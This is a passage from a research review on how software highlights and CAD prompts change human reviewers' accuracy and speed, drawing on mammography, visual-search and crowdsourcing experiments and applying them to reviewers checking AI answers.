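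The readers with prompts were also less likely to recall women who had no cancer. On cases with no marks, their d′ was about 0.7, compared with 1.1 for the readers without prompts. Without the six invisible cancers, the values were about 1.1 and 1.3. Most of the difference between the groups on unmarked cases therefore looks like the result of a stricter decision criterion among the readers with prompts.

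Alberdi and colleagues propose two ways this could happen. A reader who sees no marks may search less thoroughly and miss the abnormality, or may notice it but decide it is harmless because the software has not marked it. d′ and the criterion cannot distinguish these explanations, because a reader who stops searching early will overlook harmless features as well as cancers, and so will make fewer false recalls as well as fewer correct ones.

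The test differed greatly from normal practice. Half the women had cancer, and the software missed two-thirds of the cancers. The readers came from an earlier clinical trial with 50 readers, in which the same software missed about 30% of cancers and its prompts had no significant effect on either detection or mistaken recalls. They had got to know the software in that trial, and nobody told them that the new cases would include so many of its failures.

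Few of the readers seem to have noticed the change in the proportion of cancers the software missed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it was the same as before. Five found the prompts more useful than in the trial, because they saw fewer distracting ones. This fits the earlier argument that people notice false alarms more readily than misses. A software team could also overlook misses if it judged a smaller set of highlights by asking reviewers whether they liked it.

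### Rare targets

Cancer appears in under 1% of screening mammograms, far less often than in these studies. Rarity affects search even without an aid. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for tools among overlapping objects missed 7% of the tools when one appeared on half the trials and up to 30% when one appeared on only 1%. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report a target. In clinics, some studies have found more misses at low prevalence, while others have found little difference.

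Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) combined rare targets with unreliable prompts in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*. They pasted images of real cancers onto normal mammograms and trained people with no medical background to find them. Each of the five experiments had 24 participants. In the first two, everyone looked for one particular cancer, which appeared on either 50% or 2% of the images. The second experiment added a red box as a prompt. Among images with a cancer, the box surrounded the cancer on 60%, appeared elsewhere on 20%, and was absent on 20%.

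| Condition | Cancers missed at 50% prevalence | Cancers missed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| No aid (first experiment) | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Box around the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box on this image | 1.7% | 25.8% |

At 2% prevalence, people using the aid missed a quarter of the cancers that had no box, two and a half times the rate of people who worked without it. Weighting the three kinds of image by how often they occurred gives an overall miss rate of 11.5% with the aid, slightly higher than the 10.2% without it, so the gains on marked cancers disappeared in the overall rate.

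The software's error rates were the same at both prevalences, but a smaller share of its boxes were correct when cancers were rare. About a quarter of the images without a cancer had a box. When half the images contained cancers, 58% of all boxes surrounded one. When only 2% did, the figure was about 5%, because most boxes fell on images without a cancer. A team that measures precision on a test set where errors are more common than in use will therefore overestimate the precision its reviewers will see.

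People with the aid also spent less time on unmarked images. At low prevalence, they took about 670 milliseconds to dismiss a cancer-free image without a box, compared with 930 milliseconds in the experiment with no aid. This is consistent with a less thorough search, but the participants with the aid saw five times as many images at that prevalence, so practice may explain some of their speed.

The later experiments gave more mixed results. Kunar and colleagues replaced the single target with four cancers and four benign masses, which is closer to a radiologist's job. At low prevalence, people without an aid missed 20.0% of the cancers. A different group, given boxes, missed 3.0% of the cancers inside a box, 24.4% of those with a box elsewhere and 16.3% of those with no box. Overall, this group missed about 10%, half the rate without the aid. Misplaced boxes raised the miss rate above that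 of unaided searchers, but missing boxes did not.

But these participants also reported masses that weren't there on about 36% of the cancer-free images, against 13% without the aid. Their d′, which measures how well they could tell the images apart, was about 1.6, against about 2.0 for the unaided group, so they caught more cancers by reporting masses much more often. Another group, which did the task only at 50% prevalence, had far lower false alarm rates, so the first group may have reported so many masses partly because of who the participants were or the order in which they did the work.

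A misplaced box also affected how people judged the cancers they found. After reporting a mass, they had to say whether it was cancerous or benign. In the same experiment with boxes, they correctly classified about 72% of the cancers they found inside a box, but only 60% of those they found when the box was elsewhere on the image. This supports the second explanation by Alberdi and colleagues, that people see an abnormality but discount it because the software has not marked it. However, the participants answered within a second or two, and laypeople with nothing at stake may be more easily swayed than professionals.

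### Where people stop looking

Eye-tracking can show whether people looked at a target before they missed it. Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe used it in a 2012 study of simulated CAD, in which lay observers searched for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background. In their first experiment, observers who saw prompts marking possible targets performed better overall than those who saw none, but they missed more of the unmarked targets.

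In the second experiment, the prompts described what an item was instead of where to find it. They did not improve performance, but they also did not significantly worsen it for unmarked targets. In both experiments, prompts led people to look at a smaller share of the image. This does not always lead to more misses, perhaps because some of the area people skip contains no useful information.

The experiment that found no significant harm from the prompts should not reassure developers too much, because the prompts brought no benefit either. It also shows that recording where people looked is no substitute for counting what they missed. Section 8 discusses one proposed remedy, which is to show the prompts only after people have searched once without them.

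Prompts do not always make people search less. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports an eye-tracking study of people reading CT scans of the colon with computer-aided detection. The software drew their attention to polyps sooner, but they spent longer on the scans. A reader who carefully checks the extra marks may lose all the time that the useful marks save.

### The most effective cue when it was wrong

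*Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, by Warden, Wickens and colleagues, compared three search cues shown on a head-mounted display, a device that soldiers, pilots and warehouse workers may use to see information over their view of the world. Fifty-six students studied a picture of an object built from coloured plastic blocks, then looked for it among 48 similar objects around a room. An arrow pointed at the object, a small map marked its position, or an icon kept the picture in view. The cues were always right for half the students but failed on 17% of trials for the rest. On those trials, a lookalike had replaced the target, and the correct response was to report the target absent.

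Students were fastest with the arrow, and when it was right they were also most accurate, choosing correctly 89% of the time, compared with 80% with a correct icon and about 65% with no cue. When the aid failed, accuracy fell to 13% with the arrow and 43% with the icon. Students took somewhat longer on the failed trials, even with the arrow, which suggests that some hesitated before accepting the lookalike.

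Over all trials at this failure rate, students were still more accurate with the arrow than with the icon, at about 76% correct against 74%. If people behaved the same way at other failure rates, they would do better with the icon once the aid was right less than about 77% of the time. Below about 68%, they would do worse with the arrow than with no cue, which is close to the 70% threshold that Wickens and Dixon estimated from other experiments. These figures are rough because each student saw only two failures with each type of cue.

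When a cue failed, the arrow pointed at the wrong object, but the icon still showed the object the student was supposed to find. Students with the icon could compare it with the lookalike, while those with the arrow had to rely on memory. In that respect, the icon resembled an evidence cue and the arrow resembled an error flag. The comparison took time, and students were slower with the icon than with no cue at all. A highlight that leaves the evidence in view may therefore prevent some blind following without saving any time.

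Strong location cues may also draw attention away from things they don't mark. Warden and colleagues describe an earlier study in which soldiers wore a head-mounted display that pointed to likely enemy targets and was right 85% of the time. Compared with a hand-held display, it helped more when it was right and hurt performance more when it marked something harmless. The soldiers were also more likely to overlook important threats it had not marked. Three later experiments by Warden and colleagues, using a desktop screen, a headset and virtual reality, included an unexpected high-priority target that the cues never marked. People again followed wrong cues, but showed only a trend toward missing the unmarked target.

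### From images to text

An AI answer gives a reviewer many places to look and no obvious point to stop. In the running task, 10% of the answers are wrong, but if each answer has ten sentences and each wrong answer contains one error, only 1% of the sentences are wrong. A reviewer who checks sentence by sentence is then looking for something about as rare as cancer in a screening programme. It is an open question whether the rare-target effect depends on the share of wrong answers or of wrong sentences. Which one matters probably depends on how the reviewer divides up the work.

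Highlights can speed up searches through text. Hicks, in *Highlighting Validity and Placement of Risk Information*, tested them on drug manufacturers' web pages. Valid highlights helped people find keywords, but with invalid highlights people were only as fast and accurate as with none. People were also faster and more accurate when the keyword was at the top or middle of the page than at the bottom. Because people usually read text in order, reviewers may be more likely to miss an error near the end of a long answer than one in the first line, whether or not the program marks it.

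However, someone looking for a keyword knows when they have found it. The masses in Kunar and colleagues' experiments were also clearly distinguishable once a person looked straight at them. But a factual error such as "1859" can look correct, because the evidence against it is in another document.

Reviewers of text may search less in two ways. They may skip unmarked sentences, as people with prompts skipped parts of an image, or they may read every sentence but check sources only for the marked ones. The second habit is harder to notice and may be more common when answers are short. Trusting the marks may also save reviewers more time with text than experiments on images suggest, because opening a source can take minutes, while looking at another part of a picture takes a fraction of a second.

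## When should highlights save time without improving accuracy?

Highlights help reviewers catch the highlighted errors but can make them miss others, so the net effect on accuracy depends on which effect is larger. A small model can illustrate where the two balance, but it leaves a lot out and some of its inputs are guesses.

### How many errors must the highlights mark?

Let r be highlight recall and d0 the reviewer's detection rate without highlights. With highlights, let dh be the detection rate for marked errors and du the rate for unmarked ones. Then

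aided detection rate = r × dh + (1 − r) × du.

Provided dh is greater than du, this beats d0 only if

r > (d0 − du) / (dh − du).

In the running task, d0 is 0.70, dh is 0.80 (48 of 60) and du is 0.15 (6 of 40). The break-even recall is therefore 0.55/0.65, or about 0.85, well above the program's 0.60.

The result is less extreme for the radiologist reading mammograms in section 3, whose d0 is 0.76 and whose du is between 0.43 and 0.60. Poller and colleagues could not measure dh, because the radiologist ignored the marked areas. If dh is 0.90, break-even recall is about 0.53 when du is 0.60, and 0.70 when du is 0.43. A program with 60% recall would help if du is 0.60 and do harm if it is 0.43.

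One experiment provides all four numbers. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024), 163 people, mostly recruited online, looked for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background. A third of the images contained a T. One group saw no marks. The other two groups saw a red circle, which surrounded the T on 75% of the images that had one for one group and 25% for the other, and surrounded an L on the rest.

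| | No circles | Circles on 75% of targets | Circles on 25% of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked targets found | – | 89% | 84% |
| Unmarked targets found | – | 42% | 62% |
| All targets found | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Time to dismiss a target-free image with a circle | 4.4 s (no circle) | 3.3 s | 4.5 s |

For the 75% group, the break-even recall was 0.21/0.47, or about 0.45. The circles' recall was well above that, so people found more targets. They also finished sooner when there was no target to find. But they found a third fewer of the unmarked targets than people who saw no circles.

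The 25% group lost almost nothing on unmarked targets. They still used the circles, since they found marked targets faster than the group without circles found targets, but they kept searching afterwards. du therefore depends on how much people trust the highlights, and it tends to fall as recall improves. This means that putting a fixed du into the formula is risky, and that a program can do harm if it gets worse without anyone noticing. If the 75% group had kept its habits while recall fell to 25%, it would have found only about 54% of the targets, compared with 63% for people with no circles.

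### The same skipped reading saves time and loses errors

Suppose the highlights cover 15% of the text, and the reviewer reads all of the highlighted text and 40% of the rest. The amount of reading falls to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.40, or 49% of the original. If the reviewer catches 76% of the unmarked errors in the text they read and none in the text they skip, du is 0.40 × 0.76, or about 0.30. With dh still at 0.90, break-even recall rises to about 0.77.

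| Share of unmarked text read | Total reading | du | Break-even recall | Errors caught at 60% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.76 | 0 | 84% |
| 70% | 75% | 0.53 | 0.62 | 75% |
| 40% | 49% | 0.30 | 0.77 | 66% |
| 10% | 24% | 0.08 | 0.83 | 57% |

In this model, skipping unmarked text both saves time and causes new misses. A reviewer who still reads everything catches more errors with highlights but saves no time. If the highlights have 60% recall, the reviewer can skip a little over a quarter of the unmarked text before the detection rate drops back to 76%, the rate without highlights. This cuts reading by almost a quarter with no change in accuracy. Skipping more text saves more time, but the reviewer then misses more errors than they would without highlights.

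The model assumes that errors are spread evenly through the unmarked text and that the reviewer skips at random. A good reviewer would skip the sentences least likely to be wrong, such as one that restates the question, and would miss fewer errors than the model predicts. Radiologists seem able to do this. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammography examinations (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*). With AI support, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, but they separated cancers from normal cases better, scoring 0.97 instead of 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their reading time hardly changed.

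Marks can also make people look at more of the image. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes around possible lesions. On images where the box was right, they took 4.9 seconds longer with boxes and looked at more of the lungs. All three read the images with boxes first, so some of the extra time may reflect unfamiliarity. The fastest radiologist went along with the boxes on about 95% of the images and found only two of the 12 lesions on images with no box, compared with eight when reading without the aid. The other two found slightly more of those lesions in the session with boxes. Twelve lesions are too few to support a firm conclusion, but averages across reviewers could easily hide one person who has stopped looking beyond the marks.

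Misses can also increase when people look almost as much as before. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which ten readers judged 60 cases, first alone and six weeks later with AI. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. With AI, their eyes came to rest 0.44 times a second, down from 0.47, and for very slightly less time. These measures do not show how much of the image the readers covered, but such small changes are unlikely to explain so large a drop in detection.

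The readers may have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them, as Alberdi and colleagues suggested their own readers had. In the first experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people were also more likely to call a cancer benign when a prompt was wrong, though the same laboratory did not find this in every experiment. A reviewer who dismisses an error this way has already done the reading and saves almost no time, so a team could lose accuracy without getting faster.

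### What false marks cost

The break-even formula ignores false flags, which take time to check. Suppose the reviewer in the running task spends six minutes on each flagged answer and two and a half on each of the others. With 120 flags, the batch takes about 49 hours, compared with 67 hours at the usual four minutes an answer. If the program flagged the same 60 errors but added more false flags, the saving would disappear at about 430 flags, a precision of 14%.

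False marks also lower dh if they make the reviewer dismiss more of the real errors that the program marks. With d0 at 0.76 and du at 0.60, a drop in dh from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the break-even recall from 0.53 to 0.80. False marks can lower du as well, as they did for the mammogram reader.

Whether recall or precision matters more may depend on the kind of error. In Zheng's experiment, false marks impaired the detection of masses more than missing marks did, but the reverse was true for calcium deposits. This may be because the deposits are tiny and easy to overlook, like a wrong digit in a long answer, whereas a mass can be visible but hard to judge, like a dubious causal claim.

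A false mark can lead a reviewer to reject something that is fine, but the evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* found that readers were more likely to recall women without cancer when the software had prompted something on their mammograms. The prompts may not have caused these recalls, since the same features may have looked suspicious to both the software and the readers. In the study that AuntMinnie reports, when normal mammograms had false prompts, readers made fewer wrong recalls if they could see the prompts. The software gave each prompt a suspicion score, so a low score may have reassured them. More prompts slowed the readers down, from 25 seconds a case with none to 34 seconds with four or more.

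### When the highlight supports the answer

An evidence cue creates a different risk. If the program highlights a source passage for every answer, the formula for missed errors does not apply, because no answer is left unmarked. But most passages will appear to support their answers, which may shift the reviewer's decision criterion towards accepting.

Suppose this shift is half a unit on the d′ scale. The reviewer's d′ stays at 1.8, but the detection rate falls from 70% to about 51% and mistaken rejections fall from 10% to about 4%. Overall accuracy still rises, from 88% to about 92%. The reviewer could miss these additional errors even after reading every word.

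Evidence can also make people accept fewer AI answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI answers with a source document alone, with passages that software had retrieved from it, or with an explanation written by a language model. The explanation made them accept more answers and was associated with poorer detection of the AI's errors. The retrieved passages tended to make them accept fewer answers than the document alone did. The study suggests that participants may have preferred to reject an answer when the passages did not contain enough to confirm it. If so, incomplete evidence would make reviewers reject some correct answers.

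### Is skipping the check a sensible choice?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people rely on an AI system when checking it takes more effort than they expect it to be worth. On this effort account, over-reliance is a choice that depends on the effort and benefits of checking, although people need not weigh them consciously.

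In the running task, about 4.5% of the unflagged answers are wrong. A four-minute check costs $6 at $90 an hour. Even if the check always finds the error, it is worth doing only when accepting a wrong answer would cost more than about $130 ($6/0.045). If a highlighted source passage cuts the check to one minute, the threshold falls to about $33. However, a reviewer who earns a fixed amount per answer bears the cost of checking, while the employer bears most of the cost of a missed error, so skipping the check may be sensible for the reviewer but bad for the employer.

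Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 crowd workers, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The researchers measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions.

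On small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how many wrong suggestions people accepted. On the largest mazes, where finding the exit unaided took much more effort, people accepted fewer with the route highlighted. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, presumably because following them also took effort. In a small exploratory test, the highlight changed colour where the route crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for a correct answer was 50 cents instead of one cent.

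These experiments test effort well, but a maze is an unusually favourable case for highlights. Every wrong route had a visible flaw that anyone could find by following the route, without special knowledge. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations are rarely so perfect and that text highlights often show which words influenced a program's answer, not whether the answer is right.

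Some other results fit less well with the idea that people rely on an aid to save effort. If they do, time pressure should make them follow bad advice more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. Time pressure did not increase how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, which happened in 7% of cases. But under time pressure the experts gave more weight to the AI's estimates, and relying on them appeared to do more damage. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change in frequency, so it is only a partial objection.

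The effort account does not easily explain the operators in section 2 who opened every necessary reading and still accepted a false diagnosis, because they had already spent the effort. Checking also varies with trust. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the AI less reported using the underlying evidence more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The effort account can explain this if people who distrust the AI expect more errors. But trust explained only about 8% of the variation in how much people used the evidence, so most of the variation came from something else.

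### Can the reviewer verify the answer from the highlight?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, so a faithful account of how the AI reached the answer is not enough.

Two of their examples use highlighted text. In the first, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, which settles the question. In the second, an AI wrongly calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. To find the mistake, a person has to read the unmarked text, so the highlight saves them no time.

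When people can verify answers easily, even an inaccurate AI can help. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly, working with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, and otherwise works alone, their accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%.

They also compiled 29 results from earlier research and asked whether people with AI explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. They classified five of the explanations as allowing verification, and people did better in all five cases. People did better in three of the other 24 cases, but in those three the AI's answer and confidence score also worked without an explanation. Five of the 24 used text highlights.

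The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and the distinction is not always clear. Outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone is also a demanding standard. A highlight that made review faster at the same accuracy would be useful to many teams.

Explanations can sometimes expose an AI's mistake even when they cannot verify its answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making their own judgement, and that adding visual explanations cut this rate by about half. A heatmap of the regions that influenced a program cannot prove a diagnosis, but it can reveal a serious flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld acknowledge this but expect such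 obvious flaws to be rare.

A check can also settle one question and leave another open. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but that doesn't show that the maze has no solution. A highlighted sentence that gives 1869 as the opening date of the Suez Canal is enough to reject 1859, but if the highlighted passage never mentions the date, the reviewer still has to do the whole search. And if the answer says that no earlier canal linked the Nile to the Red Sea, no single passage can confirm it. Highlights should therefore help most with specific facts that one trustworthy source can settle, and least with claims that something is absent or judgements about a whole answer.

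### Five predictions

1. Review time falls as cue validity rises. In the experiment by Moher and colleagues, people took 3.3 seconds to find a target without circles, 2.4 seconds to find a marked one when circles were usually wrong, and 1.5 seconds when they were more often right. The saving should shrink if reviewers have to check many false marks.

2. Misses gather in unmarked text, where reviewers with highlights should catch fewer errors than reviewers without them. Patient Care Online describes a similar result from a study of screening mammograms, in which radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests for a visible lesion if the software had not marked it. If both groups of reviewers catch the same share of unmarked errors, the prediction is wrong.

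3. Highlights of unpredictable quality do more harm than highlights that reviewers know to be bad. People searched thoroughly when the circles were usually wrong, but a reviewer who can't tell where a generally good program fails has no reason to do so. This is the least secure of the five, because in the flight simulations of 1993 people monitored an aid better when its reliability varied. The difference may be whether people can notice the variation.

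4. Verdicts mislead more than evidence. When the assistant built by Jain and colleagues was wrong, raters who saw only its search results and quotations were correct 64.0% of the time, about the same as the 61.5% for raters without help. Raters who also saw its reasoning and judgements did significantly worse than unaided raters.

5. A long run of success reduces checking. In the mammogram study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten supposed AI suggestions were always correct. Afterwards, inexperienced readers classified only 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right. Every reader saw the same ten correct suggestions, so a proper test would also need a group that met a wrong one early.

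## What do machine highlights do to the work of paid crowd workers?

Crowdsourcing platforms divide large jobs into small tasks and pay many people a little for each one. Much of the evidence on text highlights comes from these workers. They have little in common with the pilots and radiologists in earlier sections, so their results help show whether the predictions in section 4 hold for text and for people who do a job for only a few minutes.

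The largest study, *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, consists of three experiments on the platform Figure Eight. Workers classified documents rather than checking AI output. The highlights were evidence cues, meant to mark the passage that answered the question. In the first two experiments, most highlights came from other crowd workers, and only the third used software to choose them. The first two can therefore show the effects of highlights of a known quality, but not how good a program's highlights would be.

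### Useful and useless highlights

Each worker in the first experiment answered one of three questions: whether a research abstract described a study involving people aged 60 or over, whether an abstract described technology for online social interaction, or whether an Amazon review was about a book.

Two researchers had already rated the highlights. A "good" or "suboptimal" highlight contained information that could help with the answer, a "neutral" one did not, and a "bad" one could lead the reader to the wrong answer. Four groups of workers saw useful highlights (good or suboptimal) on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of their documents, and useless ones on the rest. A fifth group saw all the highlights for a document merged into one, with the most frequently chosen words marked most strongly, and a sixth saw no highlights. In total, 1,337 workers made 14,085 judgements.

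| Median per worker or judgement | Older adults | Social technology | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without highlights | 67% | 67% | 94% |
| Accuracy when all highlights were useful | 78% | 67% | 94% |
| Time without highlights | 12.8 s | 32.5 s | 15.6 s |
| Time in the fastest group with highlights | 12.4 s (merged) | 18.5 s (none useful) | 9.5 s (all useful) |

On the older-adults question, the six groups did not differ significantly despite the 11-point gain (p = 0.51). Chance alone would produce differences this large about half the time. On the social technology question, the only significant difference was between the group whose highlights were all useful and the group with no useful highlights. On the book reviews, the 33% group was significantly less accurate than every other group, including the one without highlights.

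Across three questions and five kinds of highlighting, no group did significantly better than the workers without highlights, and one did significantly worse. The paper concludes that bad highlights can hurt accuracy and calls this consistent across all the datasets, which is more than these tests support.

The tests also do not show that highlights left accuracy unchanged. Workers on the two abstract questions made only eight or nine judgements each on average, so a single answer changed a worker's score by more than ten percentage points. Medians of such coarse scores can easily miss a small gain or loss.

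For the book reviews, workers whose highlights were useful a third of the time did worse than workers whose highlights were never useful. This fits the prediction that highlights of unpredictable quality do more harm than highlights that people know to be bad. Workers who see only useless highlights can learn within a page or two to ignore them, but an occasional good one gives workers a reason to keep looking at them all.

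### Why useless highlights saved time

When all the highlights were useful, workers answered the social technology and book questions significantly faster than without highlights, and the book reviews took about 40% less time. Highlights saved little time on the older-adults question, probably because workers could already scan an abstract for phrases like "aged 60 and older".

Workers who saw only useless highlights were also fast. On the social technology question they took 18.5 seconds, the shortest time of any group, while workers without highlights took 32.5. The researchers suggest that the workers with useless highlights learned to dismiss the marked text and looked elsewhere. This could explain why they were no slower than workers without highlights, but it doesn't easily explain why they were faster, because skipping a marked sentence or two cannot save that much time.

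A more likely explanation is that highlights of any kind encouraged workers to stop sooner. Nearly every group with highlights answered the social technology question significantly faster than the group without them, whether the highlights were useful or not. If workers had saved time by finding the right passage sooner, the time saved should have depended on whether the highlight marked that passage. On the book reviews, speed depended much more on the quality of the highlights, so they probably did help workers find what they needed.

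The researchers also scored the judgements according to the highlight on each document. They used the F1 score, which combines recall, here the share of relevant papers that workers called relevant, with precision, the share of papers they called relevant that really were:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For the social technology question, the score without highlights was 0.72. The scores with highlights were as follows.

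| Documents with useful highlights | Bad highlight | Neutral | Suboptimal | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.70 | – | – |
| 33% | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 66% | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 100% | – | – | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Neutral highlights made little difference, and good ones were at best slightly better than none. The very low scores all came from documents with bad highlights, which suggests that a highlight does the most harm when it supports the wrong answer, as the praise for special effects did in the film review in section 4.

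Two features of the data probably exaggerate this harm. Crowd workers chose most of the highlights to justify their own answers, so the bad ones may have come mainly from papers that people find hard to classify. F1 also falls when few of the papers are relevant. A worker who finds 70% of the relevant papers and wrongly accepts 10% of the others scores 0.78 if half the papers are relevant, but 0.54 if one in ten is. A shortage of relevant papers is unlikely to explain a score as low as 0.18 on its own, so the bad highlights probably did mislead some workers.

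Merging several people's highlights helped reduce the effect of the bad ones. On all three questions, workers who saw merged highlights had F1 scores 0.008 to 0.015 higher than workers who saw no highlights. The researchers did not test whether gains this small could be due to chance.

### Longer tasks

The second experiment used only long abstracts and the social technology question. Useful highlights appeared on 83% of documents. One version of the task put six abstracts on each page instead of three, and another doubled the number of pages to 12.

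Highlights cut the median time per abstract by 44% on the longer pages, from 23.4 seconds to 13.1, and by 34% in the task with more pages, from 31.5 seconds to 20.7. Both differences were significant. Median accuracy was 67% with and without highlights in both versions.

These workers evidently skimmed even without highlights. The long abstracts had more than 2,150 characters, or over 300 words. Most people need over a minute to read that much, but workers without highlights spent about half that time or less. In the first experiment, workers also took only one to five seconds longer to judge abstracts and reviews that were more than three times as long as the shortest ones.

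This may be why accuracy held up. The model in section 4 is based on a reviewer who reads everything until highlights provide a reason to skip some of it. Someone who already skips most of the text would find less in the unmarked part even without highlights, so highlights can cause them to miss less. Reviewers who read closely could therefore lose more accuracy than these workers did with the same highlights.

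### Highlights chosen by software

In the third experiment, 1,035 workers made 8,129 judgements on the same three questions with highlights from three programs. Two picked out the sentence that best summarised a document, whatever the question. The third, a version of Google's BERT language model trained to answer questions, looked for the passage that answered the worker's question.

| | Older adults | Social technology | Book reviews |
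|---|---|---|---|
| Share of highlights that were useful | 24–49% | 18–43% | 56–62% |
| F1 with one program's highlights | 0.82–0.84 | 0.68 | 0.89–0.91 |
| F1 with only useful machine highlights | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| F1 without highlights | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

No kind of machine highlight significantly improved workers' accuracy. On the social technology question, every kind made workers faster, even though fewer than half of any program's highlights were useful. F1 fell from 0.73 to about 0.68 on that question, making it the study's clearest case of highlights that led to faster but apparently slightly worse judgements. On the book reviews, only the highlights researchers had filtered for quality saved time.

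The three programs date from 2018 and 2019, and current language models could probably choose relevant passages far more reliably, but one of the failures may persist. The question-answering program looked for evidence even in documents that had none, so it sometimes marked a passage that made an irrelevant paper look relevant. The researchers thought it would be better in such cases to mark a passage that counted against relevance, or to mark nothing. Any program that must highlight something in every document will have the same problem.

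### Reading privacy policies

*Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites' Privacy Policies* (Wilson, Schaub and colleagues, 2016) tested machine highlights on much longer documents. Crowd workers read privacy policies averaging about 41 paragraphs and answered nine questions about each, such as whether the site shared users' location with other companies. For each question, a program highlighted the five or ten paragraphs most likely to be relevant. On average, these included 91% of the paragraphs that trained annotators had used to answer when the program highlighted five, and 94% when it highlighted ten.

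The team later found errors in its analysis. *Corrigendum for “Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites’ Privacy Policies”* revised several figures and withdrew a claim that the task seemed easier with highlights. The corrected results appear in a journal version by Wilson and colleagues (2018), *Analyzing Privacy Policies at Scale*.

| | No highlights | Ten paragraphs | Five paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
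| Median time per policy | 19 min 14 s | 18 min 21 s | 16 min 40 s |
| Answers that matched the trained annotators | 63 of 64 | 64 of 66 | 61 of 63 |

The median time was 13% shorter with five highlights, but the differences in time were not statistically significant. The paper also concludes that highlighting did not reduce accuracy, but its test was unlikely to detect a reduction. The test scored an answer only if at least eight of ten workers agreed on it and at least four of five trained annotators agreed with each other. The annotators agreed on 90 questions, but about 25 of these were excluded in each condition because too few workers agreed. The comparison therefore left out most of the hardest questions, and it included only one wrong answer without highlights and two with each kind of highlight.

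In addition, the control group's answers came from an earlier study, and only the later workers were randomly assigned to see five or ten highlights.

Just over half of the workers with highlights reported that they read unmarked text only when they could not find the answer in the marked text. Nearly all the rest said they always read some of it. Reading unmarked text only as a fallback is efficient when a policy states a practice once, but it fails if a marked paragraph promises not to share data and a later, unmarked one lists exceptions, because the reader finds an apparent answer and stops. The program's recall was above 90%, so its users rarely faced this problem. Workers with five highlights selected more supporting text from unmarked paragraphs than those with ten, so they seem to have noticed when the marks were not enough.

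### Highlighted words as explanations

Some programs highlight the words that influenced their classification of a text. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested this kind of highlight on 480 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker read 48 comments from Wikipedia discussions and chose one of four ranges to estimate how many of 54 other people had called each comment toxic. A program marked in red the words it classified as toxic. Some workers also saw the program's estimate.

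The researchers chose many comments that the program had misjudged, so that workers would have mistakes to find. The program picked the right range for only 37.5% of the chosen comments.

| | Correct | Too low | Too high | Time per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 s |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 s |
| Program's estimate | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 s |
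| Both | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 s |

Highlights alone did not significantly change accuracy or speed, but they changed which mistakes people made. Workers with highlights underestimated toxicity significantly more often and overestimated it significantly less often. The program usually left a comment unmarked if it classified it as harmless, so the absence of red effectively signaled that the comment was harmless. Carton and colleagues suggest that workers concentrated on the marked words and overlooked toxic content elsewhere, which fits the prediction about misses in unmarked text. But workers may instead have become less willing to call any comment toxic, which would produce much the same figures, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

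Workers took longer when they saw the program's estimate, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own view. Adding highlights removed that delay but did not improve accuracy. A much simpler program that marked words from a fixed list of offensive terms gave similar results, so the sophistication of the highlighting did not seem to matter here.

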